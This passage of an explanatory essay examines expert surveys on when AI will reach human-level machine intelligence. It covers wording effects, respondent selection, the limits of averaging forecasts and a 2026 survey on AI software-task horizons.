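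The two columns of dates can't both be right. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which includes every task in every job, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Yet respondents have put it at least 56 years later each time. The two questions went to different, randomly chosen groups, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the groups were large enough that the wording must explain most of the gap.

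Thinking about particular jobs may make people notice obstacles that they overlook when they think about "tasks" in general. In 2016, respondents from North America expected automating the job of AI researcher to take about 124 years, 50 years longer than HLMI. AI Impacts has found the same kind of gap in every round, and Portfolio reports that the latest paper still leaves its cause unclear. No one has shown that either wording gives more accurate forecasts, so it is selective to quote 2042 without mentioning 2098.

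Judging by the regression that Grace and colleagues published, people asked to name the year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) roughly 30% sooner than people asked for the probability by a given year. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer because they didn't know which was better.

Newer polls with other definitions give very different impressions. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% also thought it needed a fundamental discovery. The sample is small and the definition is loose, so these answers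 are better evidence of how people now use the term than of when machines will do every job.

### Who answers

Selection could bias the surveys in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. In 2016, the researchers who answered came from similar regions to those who did not, but they had fewer citations (about 2,700 on average, against 4,500) and less time in the field (8.6 years, against 11.1). Grace and colleagues called the differences small. Since neither citations nor seniority predicted the answers, these differences probably didn't distort the forecast date much.

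Unmeasured differences are a bigger concern. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got replies from about 10%. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. These people know the most about unreleased systems but have the most reason to talk up their own work, so including more of them would probably have made the forecast dates earlier but not necessarily more accurate.

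### The case for and against trusting the forecasts

Grace and colleagues acknowledged the main objection to relying on expert forecasts. Philip Tetlock had found in a long study that political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations did, and AI progress may be harder to predict than politics. They answered that technologies often improve at a surprisingly regular rate over the long run, even when no one can predict the individual breakthroughs, and that averaging many forecasts is usually more accurate than relying on one.

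Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors that respondents don't share. If 352 respondents each miss the true date by about 30 years, independently and in random directions, their average will miss by about 1.6 years. If they also share a 20-year error, the average will still be off by about 20 years. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 suggests that shared errors are large, because thousands of researchers seem to have changed their minds at about the same time. They may have learned something important in those months, but that would mean the earlier forecasts had failed to anticipate it.

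Karnofsky thought that most respondents answer such surveys off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. He also suspected that they projected past progress forward without allowing for the rush of money and researchers into the field. The milestones in mathematics and programming fit that suspicion quite well.

Forecasts with near dates are more useful because people can check them while they still remember making them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a spring 2026 survey in which respondents predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among people with a good record at forecasting in general, and 3 among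 members of the public, so expertise in AI made almost no difference to the median answer on this question. The groups disagreed much more about when the figure would reach eight hours. The good forecasters said 2028, the experts 2030, and the public 2037.
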